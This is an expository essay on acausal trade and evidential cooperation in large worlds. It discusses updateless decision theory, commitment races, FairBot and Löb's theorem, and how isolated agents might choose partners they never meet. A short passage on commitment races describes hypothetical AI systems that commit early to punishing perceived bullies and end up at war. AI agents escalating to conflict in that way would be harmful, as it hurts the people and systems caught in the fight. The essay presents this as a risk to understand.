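Under updateless decision theory (UDT), T keeps a deal even if it regrets the deal once it knows its region. One argument for this is that T would have been glad to bind itself beforehand, for instance by building a machine that fills any space-rich region with archives. If T acts as it would have bound itself to act, it gets the same benefit without building the machine or foreseeing that it would need one.

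An example from Dworkin seems to count against this. Someone holding a ticket on a longshot might have been happy, before the race, to sell it for twice what she paid, but that does not entitle anyone to take it from her at that price when the horse is about to win. A defender of UDT can agree, because nobody's earlier behaviour depended on whether she would sell at the finish. If a sponsor had given free tickets only to people he predicted would sell cheaply at the end, she would have benefited from being such a person, and her case would be like the hitchhiker's.

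The updateless reply therefore still works only if S's conduct depends on T's policy. It could depend on it because S predicts T's policy, or because S reasons as T does. If S would do the same whatever T's policy was, T's best policy in advance was to cheat.

It is also unclear how far back "in advance" goes. For almost any act, we can invent a situation in which T would have promised to do it. For example, T would have promised to leave its region empty if someone had offered it enough calculations elsewhere, but T obviously shouldn't leave it empty for that reason. Ignoring which region it was given is a modest step, since T might really have had to choose before finding out, but T could go much further and ignore what it values.

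### Deals made before anyone knows who they are

So far, T has asked what it would have promised as an agent that wants calculations. It could instead ask a question closer to Rawls's, namely what it would have agreed to before knowing whether it would be T or S, or whether it would exist at all.

Stuart Armstrong, whose work on acausal trade Treutlein draws on, leaves such deals out of his model. He imagines separate rooms, each of which may contain an agent with its own aims. Each agent can act only in its own room, where it may sacrifice some of what it wants to benefit agents in other rooms. Armstrong assumes that an agent who could have been someone else has no responsibility to serve that other agent's aims without something in return. He warns that dropping this assumption could radically change acausal trade, because all the agents might then maximise a single joint utility function.

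Suppose T knows that S's region can produce nothing. Under the ordinary deal, T owes S nothing because S has nothing to offer. But before knowing which of the two it would be, T would have wanted any space-rich region to hold 10 units of archives rather than 2 units of calculations. A deal made from that position requires T to build archives for S, even though S can never do anything in return.

Armstrong thinks deals before existence are possible but sees several problems with them. He asks why agents would accept a deal that gives them nothing when they accept it. This is a serious problem for T, because an agent that does not yet have aims cannot tell which policy would serve them best.

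The agents would also need to agree on how likely each was to turn out to be S or T. If the chance of being S is w, archives are the better use of a space-rich region when 10w is more than 2(1 − w), that is, when w is above 1/6. If T puts w at a tenth and S puts it at a half, they will disagree about which bargain they would have made. Armstrong also asks how much effort agents must make to avoid dealing with others whose existence is logically impossible. If T sets all this aside, it has an easier question to answer, which is what it would have promised knowing what it wants.

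### Commitment races

T and S might still disagree about the terms. If T gave a quarter of its region and S gave all of its own, T would average 10.75 units and S would average 6.25, slightly more than the 6 it gets without a deal. So S would have accepted these terms if T had bound itself to them before S could bind itself to anything. But S can just as easily imagine having bound itself first.

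Kokotajlo (2019) describes in *The "Commitment Races" problem* how agents can end up competing to commit first. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver notices. Parfit had seen a similar advantage. He wrote that if everyone could read everyone else, a person who always carried out threats could refuse to cooperate unless she got the largest share, and self-interested partners would give it to her.

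T and S share no clock, but Kokotajlo explains that "first" need not refer to clock time. Each agent gradually learns about the other and yields to any commitments it knows of when it chooses. So T has an incentive to fix its terms before thinking hard about S. It could do this by becoming updateless, which Kokotajlo compares to making a set of commitments all at once. He thinks acausal bargaining increases the pressure to commit early, because the other agents are examining one's reasoning and bluffing is impossible.

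This makes the imagined bargain harder to carry out. T has to think about S in detail to find out what S would have asked for, but it may then discover a commitment and give in to it. If T avoids thinking about S, it is harder to bully, but it may settle on terms that S would never accept. If each agent commits to giving a quarter and demanding everything without first thinking about the other, there is no deal, and each averages 6 units instead of the 10 it could have had.

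Agents who can harm each other may end up much worse off. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair split, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and when they meet years later they go to war. Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may not avoid this, because each benefits individually from committing sooner, and so may commit before it knows enough, even though they would all benefit from thinking longer first. He says he holds these claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big.

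T probably can't gain anything merely by imagining that it committed first. Dworkin's card player might admit that he would have accepted a rule if the other player had insisted on it, and add that he is lucky nobody did. S can say the same about terms that T only imagines having insisted on. Those terms should affect S's choice only if T really would refuse to deliver on any others and S can tell. But S might equally be an agent that refuses anything less than an equal swap, and if T can tell that, T does better to offer one.

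## How an agent could predict a partner it never meets

T and S cannot observe each other, so T can tailor its offer to S only if it can work out what S would accept, and S can reward T for delivering only if it can work out that T would deliver. An agent might treat its own choice as evidence about agents who reason as it does, run a model of the other agent, or try to prove what the other agent will do.

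### Similar reasoning

An agent needs the least knowledge when it relies on similarity, as in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), because it only has to believe that others reason about choices as it does. Oesterheld illustrates ECL with an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can advance her own aim by 1 unit, or advance the aims of distant agents who care about other things by 100 units, for instance by founding a happy society that produces interesting art. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of both interesting things and suffering, and she could easily relieve the suffering. If the two think alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too.

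The two agents have different acts available to them. One could found a society, and the other could end blood sports. They share only the more general question of whether to help distant value systems when doing so requires little sacrifice. The argument works only if both see themselves as deciding that question.

The strength of the evidence depends on how similar the agents are. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, each of twenty players can either give $2 to every other player or take $5 for herself. Everyone gets $38 if all of them give, and $5 if all of them take. A player can be certain that exact copies of her in identical circumstances will choose as she does. Near-copies might differ in a forgotten childhood memory or in their skill at basketball, or might read the same letter in a different font, but none of this affects how they reason about the game, so she can still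 be almost certain. With strangers, the differences start to affect the reasoning itself, and her choice becomes weaker evidence of theirs.

Giving is worthwhile for her if it makes each of the other nineteen more likely to give by at least 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. She might reasonably doubt that her choice is such strong evidence about strangers, but with a thousand other players, a quarter of a percentage point would be enough. This is why Oesterheld applies the idea to the whole universe, which may well be infinite and contain vast numbers of agents. He supposes that 99.99% of them do not correlate with us at all. If a billion of the rest do, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

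Large numbers do not settle the matter, though, because T's choice is also evidence about distant agents who share T's aims. If T gives up calculations to build archives, those agents probably will too, and T loses their calculations as well as its own. Suppose that every agent is badly placed, so that each can make either 2 units of what it values or 10 units of what the other kind values. Let there be N agents like T and M agents like S. Let T's cooperating raise the probability of cooperation by d for each agent like T and by e for each agent like S. T then gains 10Me and loses 2Nd, along with its own 2 units, which hardly matter if N and M are large. Cooperating pays when

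Me / Nd > 1/5

Making the universe a thousand times larger or halving both correlations leaves this ratio unchanged. Treutlein finds something similar in a more general model. When there are many players, what an agent produces for itself no longer affects the calculation. The agent then has to weigh what it gains from other kinds of agent against what it loses through its own kind, according to how common it thinks each kind is.

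An agent can follow evidential decision theory (EDT) whatever it values. Oesterheld is therefore sceptical of the objection that we correlate only with near-copies of ourselves, who would share our values and so have nothing to trade. If the objection were right, d would be large and e close to zero, in the terms above. His argument is a good reason to think that e is above zero. But if the two populations are equally large, e has to be more than a fifth of d, and Oesterheld suspects that there is no simple general method for working out how decisions correlate.

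He offers the useful rule that correlations follow reasons. If Anna injures her right arm and bandages it with her left hand, we can expect Bob, who has injured his left arm, to use his right hand. We don't conclude that people tend to bandage their right arms whether or not they are injured. Similarly, someone who cooperates because she accepts the argument for ECL gets no evidence about people who reject it. If nineteen players all make fun of the argument, cooperating with them because of it is fruitless.

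The rule also explains why a player called Dennis can't do better by deciding that everyone should cooperate except people called Dennis. He makes that exception because he wants the largest payoff for himself, and the same reason would lead a player called Dana to make an exception for people called Dana.

An agent's cooperation might make some distant agents less likely to cooperate. Two agents might always do the opposite of each other, but three cannot all be opposites, because if A is the opposite of B and B is the opposite of C, then A and C match. Oesterheld generalises this using covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs in a group of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but cannot be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero in a large group. So T's choices might run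 against everyone else's, but this can't be true of most agents.

A more serious weakness is that an agent's own choice stops being evidence about the others' choices once the agent knows what they are doing. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has read players' replies for years and can predict them almost perfectly. As a player hands him a card marked C, for cooperate, he tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Her own choice now gives her hardly any further evidence about theirs, so she changes her card to D. The others have heard much the same from him and do the same.

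Experiments show some sign of this effect. Oesterheld cites work in the tradition of the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 3% of players cooperated after learning that the other player had defected, and 16% after learning that the other had cooperated. When they knew nothing about the other's choice, 37% cooperated. Players would behave this way if they treated their own choice as evidence of the other's, although the usual explanation is that they were irrational.

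T and S have no postal worker, but a sufficiently good model of S would cause the same problem. If T used the model to look up what S was going to do, T's choice would stop being evidence about S's choice. An agent that models its partner therefore needs the partner's choice to depend on the agent's own choice in some other way.

### Running a model of the other agent

Simulation could provide that dependence between completely different agents, but it requires much more knowledge. S and T would each need a complete working model of the other.

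Suppose T's model shows that S is planning to cheat. T decides to cheat as well, S sees this in its model of T, and both end up worse off than they could have been. Advocates of acausal trade suggest that the two could instead negotiate inside their models. T thinks of an offer, which S finds in its model of T. S decides to accept, and T finds the acceptance in its model of S. They exchange no messages, and each can use its model to check that the other will deliver.

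Two agents that model each other run into a problem, because an accurate model of S includes S's model of T, which includes T's model of S, and so on without end. Oesterheld describes two agents that each cooperate if and only if the other does. To decide, T must work out what S will do, which requires working out what T itself will do. A faster computer would not help, because T can't finish a task that requires it to finish the same task first.

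In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that uses randomness to escape the loop. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes it, the program cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it, and cooperates if and only if the simulated opponent does.

Suppose two players both use this program with ε set at 5%. Each will probably simulate the other, which will probably run a simulation of its own, and so on. But every program in the chain has a 5% chance of cooperating without running a simulation, and eventually one does. The program simulating it copies that move, and so does each program further up the chain, including the real player's. The chain has 20 programs on average, and there is only about a 0.6% chance that it has more than 100.

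An opponent gains nothing by cheating against this program if ε is small. With Rose and Bill's payoffs, the program cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects, so that opponent averages 1.2 when it could have had 3. Defecting only occasionally doesn't help either, because the simulated opponent defects just as often as the real one.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* also reports that Oesterheld proved a correspondence between a wider family of such programs and repeated games. A program that simulates its opponent responds to the simulated move, much as a player in a repeated game responds to the previous round. The nested simulations therefore create something like the threat of punishment that is missing from a one-off game.

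The method runs into difficulty with more than two players because the simulations multiply. If a program has to simulate two others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε at 5%, that is 1.9 new simulations each, or more than 600 at the tenth level. The number keeps growing unless ε is at least one half, and a program that cooperates outright half the time is easy to exploit.

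### Proving what the other agent will do

We can sometimes tell what a program will do without running it, just as we can tell that the product of two odd numbers is odd without multiplying them. If T could prove that S will deliver, it would not need to simulate S.

Game theorists have studied this possibility by letting players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One simple program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Rose and Bill both submit it, they both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching.

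Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this equilibrium is fragile. If Rose adds a comment to her code, which has no effect on what the code does, the two programs no longer match, and both defect. They would also defect if one player wrote the program in C++ and the other in Python. Such a program is of little use to T and S, who have had no chance to agree on their code.

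FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, an opponent cannot exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defecting opponent will cooperate.

When FairBot plays against FairBot, both programs cooperate if the search limit is high enough. This is surprising because each program seems to be waiting for the other and neither has an instruction to cooperate on faith, so it looks as though both will search until they reach the limit and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

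The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It states that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about some statement, then it can prove the statement itself. A system can therefore prove that its own proofs are reliable only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because we might expect a trustworthy system to be able to do so for every statement, even false ones.

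Let p be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. Setting aside the length limit, the argument goes as follows:

1. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will.
2. So if p is provable, both will find a proof of it, both will cooperate, and p will be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove p.
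5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The argument for step 4 uses a sentence L, which logicians can construct so that it amounts to "if L is provable, then p". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove both L and that L is provable, and from these it can prove p. By step 2, if p is provable, p is true. So if L is provable, p is true. This statement is L, so we have now proved L. L is therefore provable, and p follows.

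Earlier results of this kind concerned idealised agents that no computer could run, because they could consider proofs of any length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that actual programs that always finish can cooperate. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. The permitted length has to increase with the length of the opponent's code, since proofs about longer programs tend to be longer. Any two fair programs with high enough limits cooperate, even if they use different languages and methods and have nothing else in common.

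Critch's result doesn't make FairBot practical. If the limit on proof length is too low, FairBot defects against a copy of itself, and Critch's example of a high limit is 10^100 characters. Trying every possible proof in turn is also hopeless, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of just 100 symbols. A real agent would have to find the proof by understanding the problem, as in the five steps above.

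Even so, proof has an important advantage over simulation when two agents reason about each other. A simulation of S has to run S's simulation of T, and every further simulation inside that one. A proof can refer to S's proofs without containing them, so the reasoning can end after a few lines. Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem, is a clear example. It applies to agents who cooperate if they can prove that a proof of everyone's cooperation would lead everyone to cooperate. The proof that they all cooperate takes six lines, doesn't need a self-referring sentence like L, and works for any number of agents.

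This means proof takes much less computation for programs as simple as FairBot. It may not save computation for a complicated agent, since running a complicated program is often the only known way to find out what it does. T would have to hope that the part of S that decides about trades is simple enough to reason about, even if the rest of S is not.

Agents using different methods may still be able to cooperate. Suppose FairBot plays against Oesterheld's simulating program. If FairBot can prove that the simulator will cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and then the simulator cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot. So Löb's theorem applies again, and both cooperate if FairBot's proof-search limit is high enough and the simulator has time to run the whole search.

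FairBot is also a little too generous. It cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 3 when it could safely have had 5. In a trade, S must deliver if T would *and not otherwise*, but FairBot checks only the first half. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives the code for a more prudent program, which also requires a proof that its opponent would very probably defect against a program that always defects. The requirement is only "very probably" because Oesterheld's program occasionally cooperates regardless of its opponent.

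### When there is no description to start from

Both simulation and proof begin with a description of the other agent. FairBot needs its opponent's code just to write down the statement it is trying to prove. Critch calls reading each other's source code an extreme scenario for two people but a trivial one for computer systems. That assumes the computers can send each other files, which T and S cannot do even if both are computers.

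If T and S had met before they became isolated, they could have exchanged code, though each would have to trust that the other hadn't changed since. Otherwise T would have to work out S's code without ever having seen it. One speculative suggestion is that an agent with enormous computing power could start from the simplest possible laws of physics, simulate the universes they lead to, and see which agents appear. T would then have a great many candidates and no way to tell which is real, unless it assumed that all of those universes exist. T couldn't feasibly guess the code directly, because there are about 10^301 different programs that are 1,000 bits long, and S's program is probably far longer.

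T could instead try to prove something about a whole class of agents, but that would not make a fair S cooperate. T can prove Critch's theorem without S's code, so it can know that fair agents with high enough limits would cooperate if they could read each other's code. But a fair S cooperates when it finds a proof about T's program, and S doesn't have that program. Two FairBots that cannot read each other's code will find no proofs, so both will defect.

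T and S could relax the requirement and cooperate with any agent that is *probably* fair. But then, as with a forecast from group statistics, S would treat T the same way whether or not T was fair. T would have to rely on similarity again for a reason not to cheat.

This leaves T to reason about types of agent. In Treutlein's model, a type consists of an agent's values and circumstances. The players do not know which individuals exist. Each has only probabilities for what type any other player is, and expects players of the same type to act alike. Instead of S's code, T would need estimates of how common agents who want archives are, and how likely they are to keep the deal if T keeps it and if T does not.

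Suppose T is sure that some agent S wants archives. T thinks there is a 30% chance that S is of a type whose choice would match T's nine times out of ten, whichever way T chose, and a 70% chance that S chooses for unrelated reasons. S is then more likely to keep the deal if T keeps it than if T doesn't, by 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 24 percentage points. That is just above the 20 points T needs before it learns which region it has, but well below the 40 it needs afterwards.

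This is much more realistic for an isolated agent than reading code, but the result depends entirely on the 30% and nine-in-ten figures, which Treutlein's model does not supply. He deliberately sets aside what makes different agents' decisions depend on one another and how anyone could tell whether they do. He also assumes that all the players would assign the same probabilities to types before learning their own, an assumption he thinks it is important for future work to relax. T and S have never communicated, so they may well disagree about which types are common.

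Oesterheld and Treutlein both regard cooperation based on similarity as a special case of acausal trade, in which agents rely on their similarity instead of modelling each other. Oesterheld thinks this makes trade much easier, because agents who already know that they reason alike can skip the modelling and avoid its infinite loop. He therefore recommends this kind of trade to humans, and notes that people usually discuss acausal trade only in connection with superintelligent AI.

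Treutlein agrees that people may be capable of ECL and that acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems, but he sees "no principled distinction" between the two. Unless S is an exact copy of T, T has to ask what a similar agent would decide in a similar situation, given that T decides to cooperate. S is asking the same question about T. What T should believe about S therefore depends partly on T's own choice, so T can't settle its beliefs first and then pick the best act. This is a milder form of the loop that agents face when they simulate each other.

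If Treutlein is right, T can rely on similarity to avoid modelling S only when the two are practically identical, in which case they would probably want the same things and have little to trade. Treutlein still thinks people should form the best beliefs they can about distant agents, partly by asking how those agents would reason and imagining how a negotiation with them would go. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's work, thought writers on ECL had paid too little attention to this problem, and connected it to some of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

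## How imagining a deal narrows the set of partners

T doesn't know who exists beyond its reach, so it can't start by finding a partner and asking what that partner wants. The LessWrong commenter who set out the four steps argued that an agent can instead start by imagining the trade it wants, which narrows the set of plausible entities to those who would accept that trade. Once T has pictured swapping archives for calculations, it can stop considering agents who want neither.

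T starts with the candidate agents, meaning all the agents that, for all T knows, might exist beyond its reach. It hopes to end up with the partner set, the agents it could really trade with. A candidate belongs to the partner set if it passes six tests:

1. It would gain from the deal.
2. It can deliver its side.
3. It reasons about unreachable partners in this way at all.
4. It arrives at the same deal.
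5. It counts agents like T among its own partners.
6. It would keep its side if T would, and not otherwise.

Invented numbers can illustrate how quickly the group shrinks. Suppose we start with 1,000,000 candidates and consider only whether they would gain, whether they reason this way, and whether they reach the same deal. Each percentage applies to the agents remaining from the row above.

| | Archives for calculations | A more elaborate deal |
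|---|---|---|
| Would gain | 20%, leaving 200,000 | 60%, leaving 600,000 |
| Reason this way at all | 5%, leaving 10,000 | 5%, leaving 30,000 |
| Reach the same deal | 10%, leaving 1,000 | 1%, leaving 300 |

The simple swap leaves 1,000 agents, and the other tests would remove more. If half of the 1,000 could deliver, half of that group saw agents like T as partners, and half of the remaining agents would keep their side of the deal, T would have 125 partners.

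In the more elaborate deal, T promises to divide its region between archives, gardens and concerts according to a complicated formula. Three times as many candidates would gain from this, but very few of them, only 300, would think of the same formula. These 300 are not necessarily among the 1,000 who thought of the simple swap. One may be a gardener with no interest in archives, while an archive-lover who expects the simple swap is no longer a partner. T can't partner with both groups because it has only one region to promise.

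### Selecting partners does not create them

Someone who posts a card offering a bicycle for a left-handed guitar narrows down who might call her. But writing the card doesn't add any left-handed guitars to the town or give her any information about how many there are. She will learn a little from whether anyone calls, whereas T will never hear anything.

When T imagines a deal, it selects the agents its policy is meant for. Imagining the deal does not create those agents or make them more common, and it gives T no evidence about which worlds are real. If T thought there was a 40% chance that any such agent wanted archives, its estimate should still be 40% afterward.

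T imagines the same deal whether all million candidates exist or only one does, but its chance of having a partner differs greatly. If all of them exist, so do the 1,000 agents in the example. If only one exists and T has no idea which, there is a one in a thousand chance that it is among those 1,000. That 0.1% chance is far too small, because T needed the other side to be at least 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate if T did.

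Every agent in the partner set delivers by definition, so if S is a partner, S will certainly deliver to a T that delivers. This makes it easy to overlook that T's decision depends on how likely S is to be a partner. Restricting its attention to agents who pass every test does not make T any surer that such an agent exists.

Selection is still useful to T. Most candidates will do the same thing whatever T does, perhaps because they have never thought about agents they can't reach. They contribute equally to T's aims whether T keeps the deal or cheats, so they don't affect which choice is better for T. T can ignore nearly all of the million without finding out what they want, as long as their actions really don't depend on its choice.

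### Why an offer needs less than a question

The commenter made the narrowing claim to contrast trade with communication. The questioner had imagined two isolated universes, each containing an elaborate mind and a simpler counterpart of the other universe's elaborate mind. Theorems guaranteed that each counterpart would respond to anything exactly as the original would. The questioner asked whether the two elaborate minds would be communicating if each talked to the other's counterpart.

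The commenter answered that acausal trade might work because it doesn't require communication, and that a real transfer of information would be impossible. Suppose T is 70% confident that most distant regions are rich in time. It could simulate minds from worlds where that is true, which would say yes, and minds from worlds where it is false, which would say no. If T simulates ten minds in proportion to its confidence, about seven will say yes, and T will have learned nothing. If it uses any other proportion, the answers will mislead it.

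T can address an offer to "whoever would accept this" without knowing which agents fit that description. Addressing a question to "whoever knows the answer" wouldn't be useful, because to learn from the replies, T would need to know which of its simulated minds came from a world like the real one, and knowing that would already give it the answer.

The questioner replied that the narrowing claim did not seem relevant, since the original question was not whether one can get answers by creating minds that know them. That complaint is fair. In the thought experiment, the theorems already guarantee that each counterpart matches a real mind elsewhere. The claim helps explain trade, but knowing who would accept a trade doesn't help to decide whether talking to an exact match counts as communicating.

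The questioner also pointed out that we can sometimes become more certain of something just by thinking about it longer. The commenter had accepted a version of this, granting that T could create a mind to work out the millionth digit of pi, though that would be as hard as working it out directly.

T can discover some things about its possible partners by thought alone. It can work out what terms an archive-lover would accept. If T thought of the swap within minutes, it also has some evidence that others who think as it does will think of it too. But T learns only what such agents would do if they existed. It has to estimate how many archive-lovers there are from whatever else it knows about the universe.

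### Partners have to select each other

The commenter's condition, that an entity *would accept* the trade, is too weak. An agent might accept if someone proposed the trade, but nobody will. If the agent doesn't think of the trade on its own, it will do nothing for T.

T can also get acceptance easily by imagining terms that are bad for itself. If T imagines giving its whole region away and asking for nothing, practically every archive-lover would accept, but none of them would be a partner, because they would give nothing in return.

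Even an agent who thinks of the right swap may intend it for a different kind of partner. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents who reach the deal will trade only with agents whose regions are at least as large as its own, and T's region is smaller than 900 of theirs. Those 900 have imagined the same exchange and would gain from T's archives, but they will not run calculations for agents like T, which leaves T with 100 possible partners. For T and S to trade, each must select agents like the other.

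S has never observed T, so it can select T only as an agent of a certain kind. Armstrong points out that S may have a statistical picture of how universes begin and how often life evolves, and may have run some simulations, but knows nothing about T in particular. If T is unusual, S doesn't know that, and T can't tell S that it exists and deserves more trade.

Suppose only one in ten calculation-lovers keeps its deals, and T is one that does. S will decide whether to run calculations by considering all calculation-lovers, without giving T extra weight for being more reliable than the rest.

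An unusual agent is also under less pressure to cooperate. Armstrong imagines a community of humans who all want the same thing and put one person in charge of pursuing it. By coincidence, that person's way of making decisions is unconnected to the others'. Distant agents can't know this, so they will treat humanity the same whatever the person decides, and it may be rational for the person to abandon acausal trade entirely. The community can't gain this advantage by choosing such a leader on purpose, because the choice would then be more likely, and distant agents could allow for it.

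Agents may disagree about how rare one of them is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that agents of T's type make up one in a thousand of all agents, and a 99% chance that they make up one in a billion. S, which is of another type, expects them to make up about one in 100,000. If T takes its own existence as evidence, weighting each possibility by how common its type would be, it becomes almost certain of the higher figure. T's estimate is then about a hundred times S's. As Armstrong notes, only agents of T's type can draw this conclusion, so T can expect to trade mainly with them.

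Armstrong concludes that if every agent is unusual enough and their aims differ enough, there may be no acausal trade at all. How serious this is depends on which peculiarities matter. S doesn't need to know T's history or sense of humor. If S's policy covers any agent that wants calculations and keeps its deals, T can be very odd in other ways and still qualify.

### A partner picked out by description alone

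*Possible Girls* (Sinhababu, 2008), a philosophical paper about love, presents an extreme case of selection by description. Lewis, who thought that even duplicates should defect against each other, also defended modal realism, the view that possible worlds are isolated from one another in space, time and causation, and are just as real and concrete as our own (Baltimore, 2014, *Modal Realism, Counterpart Theory, and Unactualized Possibilities*). *Possible Girls* argues that if Lewis is right, modal realists in different worlds can fall in love.

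Sinhababu explained the idea in a 2017 interview with Linch. He was single and lonely when he read Lewis's book, and he realised that if there is a world for every way things could have been, some of those worlds contain lovely and lonely women who believe Lewis's theory and have crushes on him. He could never meet them. To have a girlfriend, he needed to pick out one particular woman who loved him and not one of the many similar men in other worlds. The paper offers a method for doing this.

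Her knowledge of him makes the selection mutual. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Impossible lovers and trans-world love letters* (2018), she knows every stage of his life "down to a microphysical description", so she knows that he is thinking of her. He finds himself standing up straighter as a result. She knows much more about him than S could know about T, and this would answer Armstrong's worry completely, since she can tell him apart from everyone who resembles him.

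Sinhababu's paper also considers love letters between worlds. If he describes his girlfriend as the woman who wrote a certain letter, he adds a condition to the description. One reader of the paper complained that this amounts to changing girlfriends with every letter, and another answered that the description covered all the letters from the start. T, however, doesn't care which archive-lover runs its calculations, so a long description only hurts it by excluding agents who would have done just as well.

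The bigger difference is that modal realism guarantees that every possible partner exists. When Linch asked about relationships with several people at once, Sinhababu replied that only some versions of a given person would want one, but that it is enough to specify those versions. T can't rely on this unless it accepts modal realism, which, as Sinhababu acknowledges, hardly anyone does. A person can also unknowingly describe something impossible, which even Lewis's worlds don't contain.

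Modal realism would not solve T's problem either, because it would guarantee both an S that delivers if and only if T does and an S that delivers if and only if T does *not*. It may be enough for love that the right person exists somewhere, but T needs to know which kind of agent is more common to decide what to do with its region. The theory that every possible agent exists does not settle that. If there are infinitely many of both kinds, it is not even clear what "more common" means.

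### Whom a cooperator should benefit

In acausal trade, T serves S in the hope that S will serve T. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent can serve others who could never do anything for it, so more agents can benefit. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of people who reason alike. Each can either give the next person $5 or take $2 for herself. Nobody can repay the person behind her, and nobody knows her place in the line. Each person probably has someone behind her who will choose as she does, so she can expect $5 if she gives and only $2 if she takes.

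If the players know their places, the scheme can collapse. The first player has nobody behind her, so she takes the $2. The second player can see that the first will take, so he takes too, and each later player reasons the same way. Oesterheld notes that players who follow updateless decision theory (UDT) would still give, because they would have wanted that policy before learning their places.

Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to a man called Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that computation alone can't produce it. Luca also believes in other universes that are purely computational. He cares about nothing that happens there, so their inhabitants can do nothing for him, but he can advance their aims while barely setting back his own. Oesterheld thinks Luca should do so, because this makes it more likely that agents Luca can't help will advance his aims elsewhere.

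An agent S with a barren region would fail T's test because it could not deliver its side of the deal, but it could still benefit from ECL. Oesterheld thinks cooperators can safely exclude only agents who do not take part in ECL at all. Every cooperator knows this rule will not exclude her, so she loses nothing when others adopt it. Any stricter rule is risky. If T excludes agents with small regions, agents who think like T may do the same, and some of them will consider T's region small and exclude T.

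Nobody has to enforce the rule. T's archives also benefit archive-lovers who would never help anyone, but benefiting them takes no extra resources. In the most idealised version, all cooperators choose alike and each can help one other cooperator picked at random. Helping is then worthwhile whenever it advances the other's aims more than the agent could advance its own. T meets this condition because it can produce 10 units of archives for another cooperator but only 2 units of calculations for itself.

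The requirement is stricter when correlations are weaker. If two agents match each other's choices only 80% of the time, each should help the other only if helping produces more than 5/3 of what it would otherwise produce for itself. This suggests that agents should favour those who reason most like them. Oesterheld leaves open whether the result holds when many agents are involved, and whether cooperators would split into clusters of similar reasoners.

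Some agents are impossible to benefit. Oesterheld gives three examples:

- The Namuhs care only about their own species, which could not exist under our laws of physics.
- A civilisation of brilliant mathematicians values only new mathematical knowledge, and will probably find anything we could discover before we do.
- A queen wants only paperclips, a king in another universe wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel. Every ton that one uses for the other is a ton lost to its own aim, so they have nothing to gain from a deal.

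An agent also has to know roughly what the others value. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so an attempt to satisfy them could go badly wrong if it omitted one detail. An attempt that left out our dislike of boredom, for example, might produce a single excellent experience repeated until the end of time. Oesterheld is less pessimistic and considers endless repetition of something happy much better than a world full of suffering.

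He adds that a cooperator does not have to hit any particular target. If agents' values lie close together, an attempt to serve one group that misses slightly will serve others with similar values. If the values form small clusters with wide gaps between them, a near miss may please nobody. T would face this problem if archive-lovers each insisted on a different kind of archive.

A further question is whether to serve the values agents have or the ones they would have if they knew more. If a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water without knowing that it is poisoned, we obviously should not give it to her. But Oesterheld warns that people are tempted to correct others' values until they match their own. He worries about wild animal suffering, and could tell himself that environmentalists would agree with him about nature if they understood it better. Environmentalists could equally tell themselves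 that he would want nature left alone if he took the time to appreciate it. T should be suspicious if it concludes that a well-informed archive-lover would really prefer calculations.

### Agents who would punish the same act

T considers only agents who would accept its deal, so all of them want archives. Other agents may detest archives, and may run fewer calculations if they expect agents like T to build them. T could reasonably ignore agents who would act the same whatever it did, but agents who detest archives do care what it chooses.

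The same difficulty arises for Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that we should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is finite. Critics reply that there might be any number of gods, including some who reward unbelief or punish worship of the wrong god, and Pascal gives no reason to single out his own. One critic of acausal trade suspects that whenever someone recommends a particular distant partner, there are countless rivals, all wanting different things, that the person would prefer us not to think about.

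Another critic applies this to the student who leaves an apple for a vanished civilisation. Perhaps only one agent in 10^100, or fewer, cares whether there are apples in that spot, and half of those might want it kept free of apples. On this view, the student can't tell which group is larger and would do better to think about other things.

The size of the damage is easy to calculate. Suppose that if T keeps its deal, x distant agents each produce 5 more units of calculations on average than they otherwise would, and y distant agents each produce 5 fewer. Keeping the deal costs T 1 unit on average in its own region. Leaving aside other agents like T, its net gain is

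5(x − y) − 1

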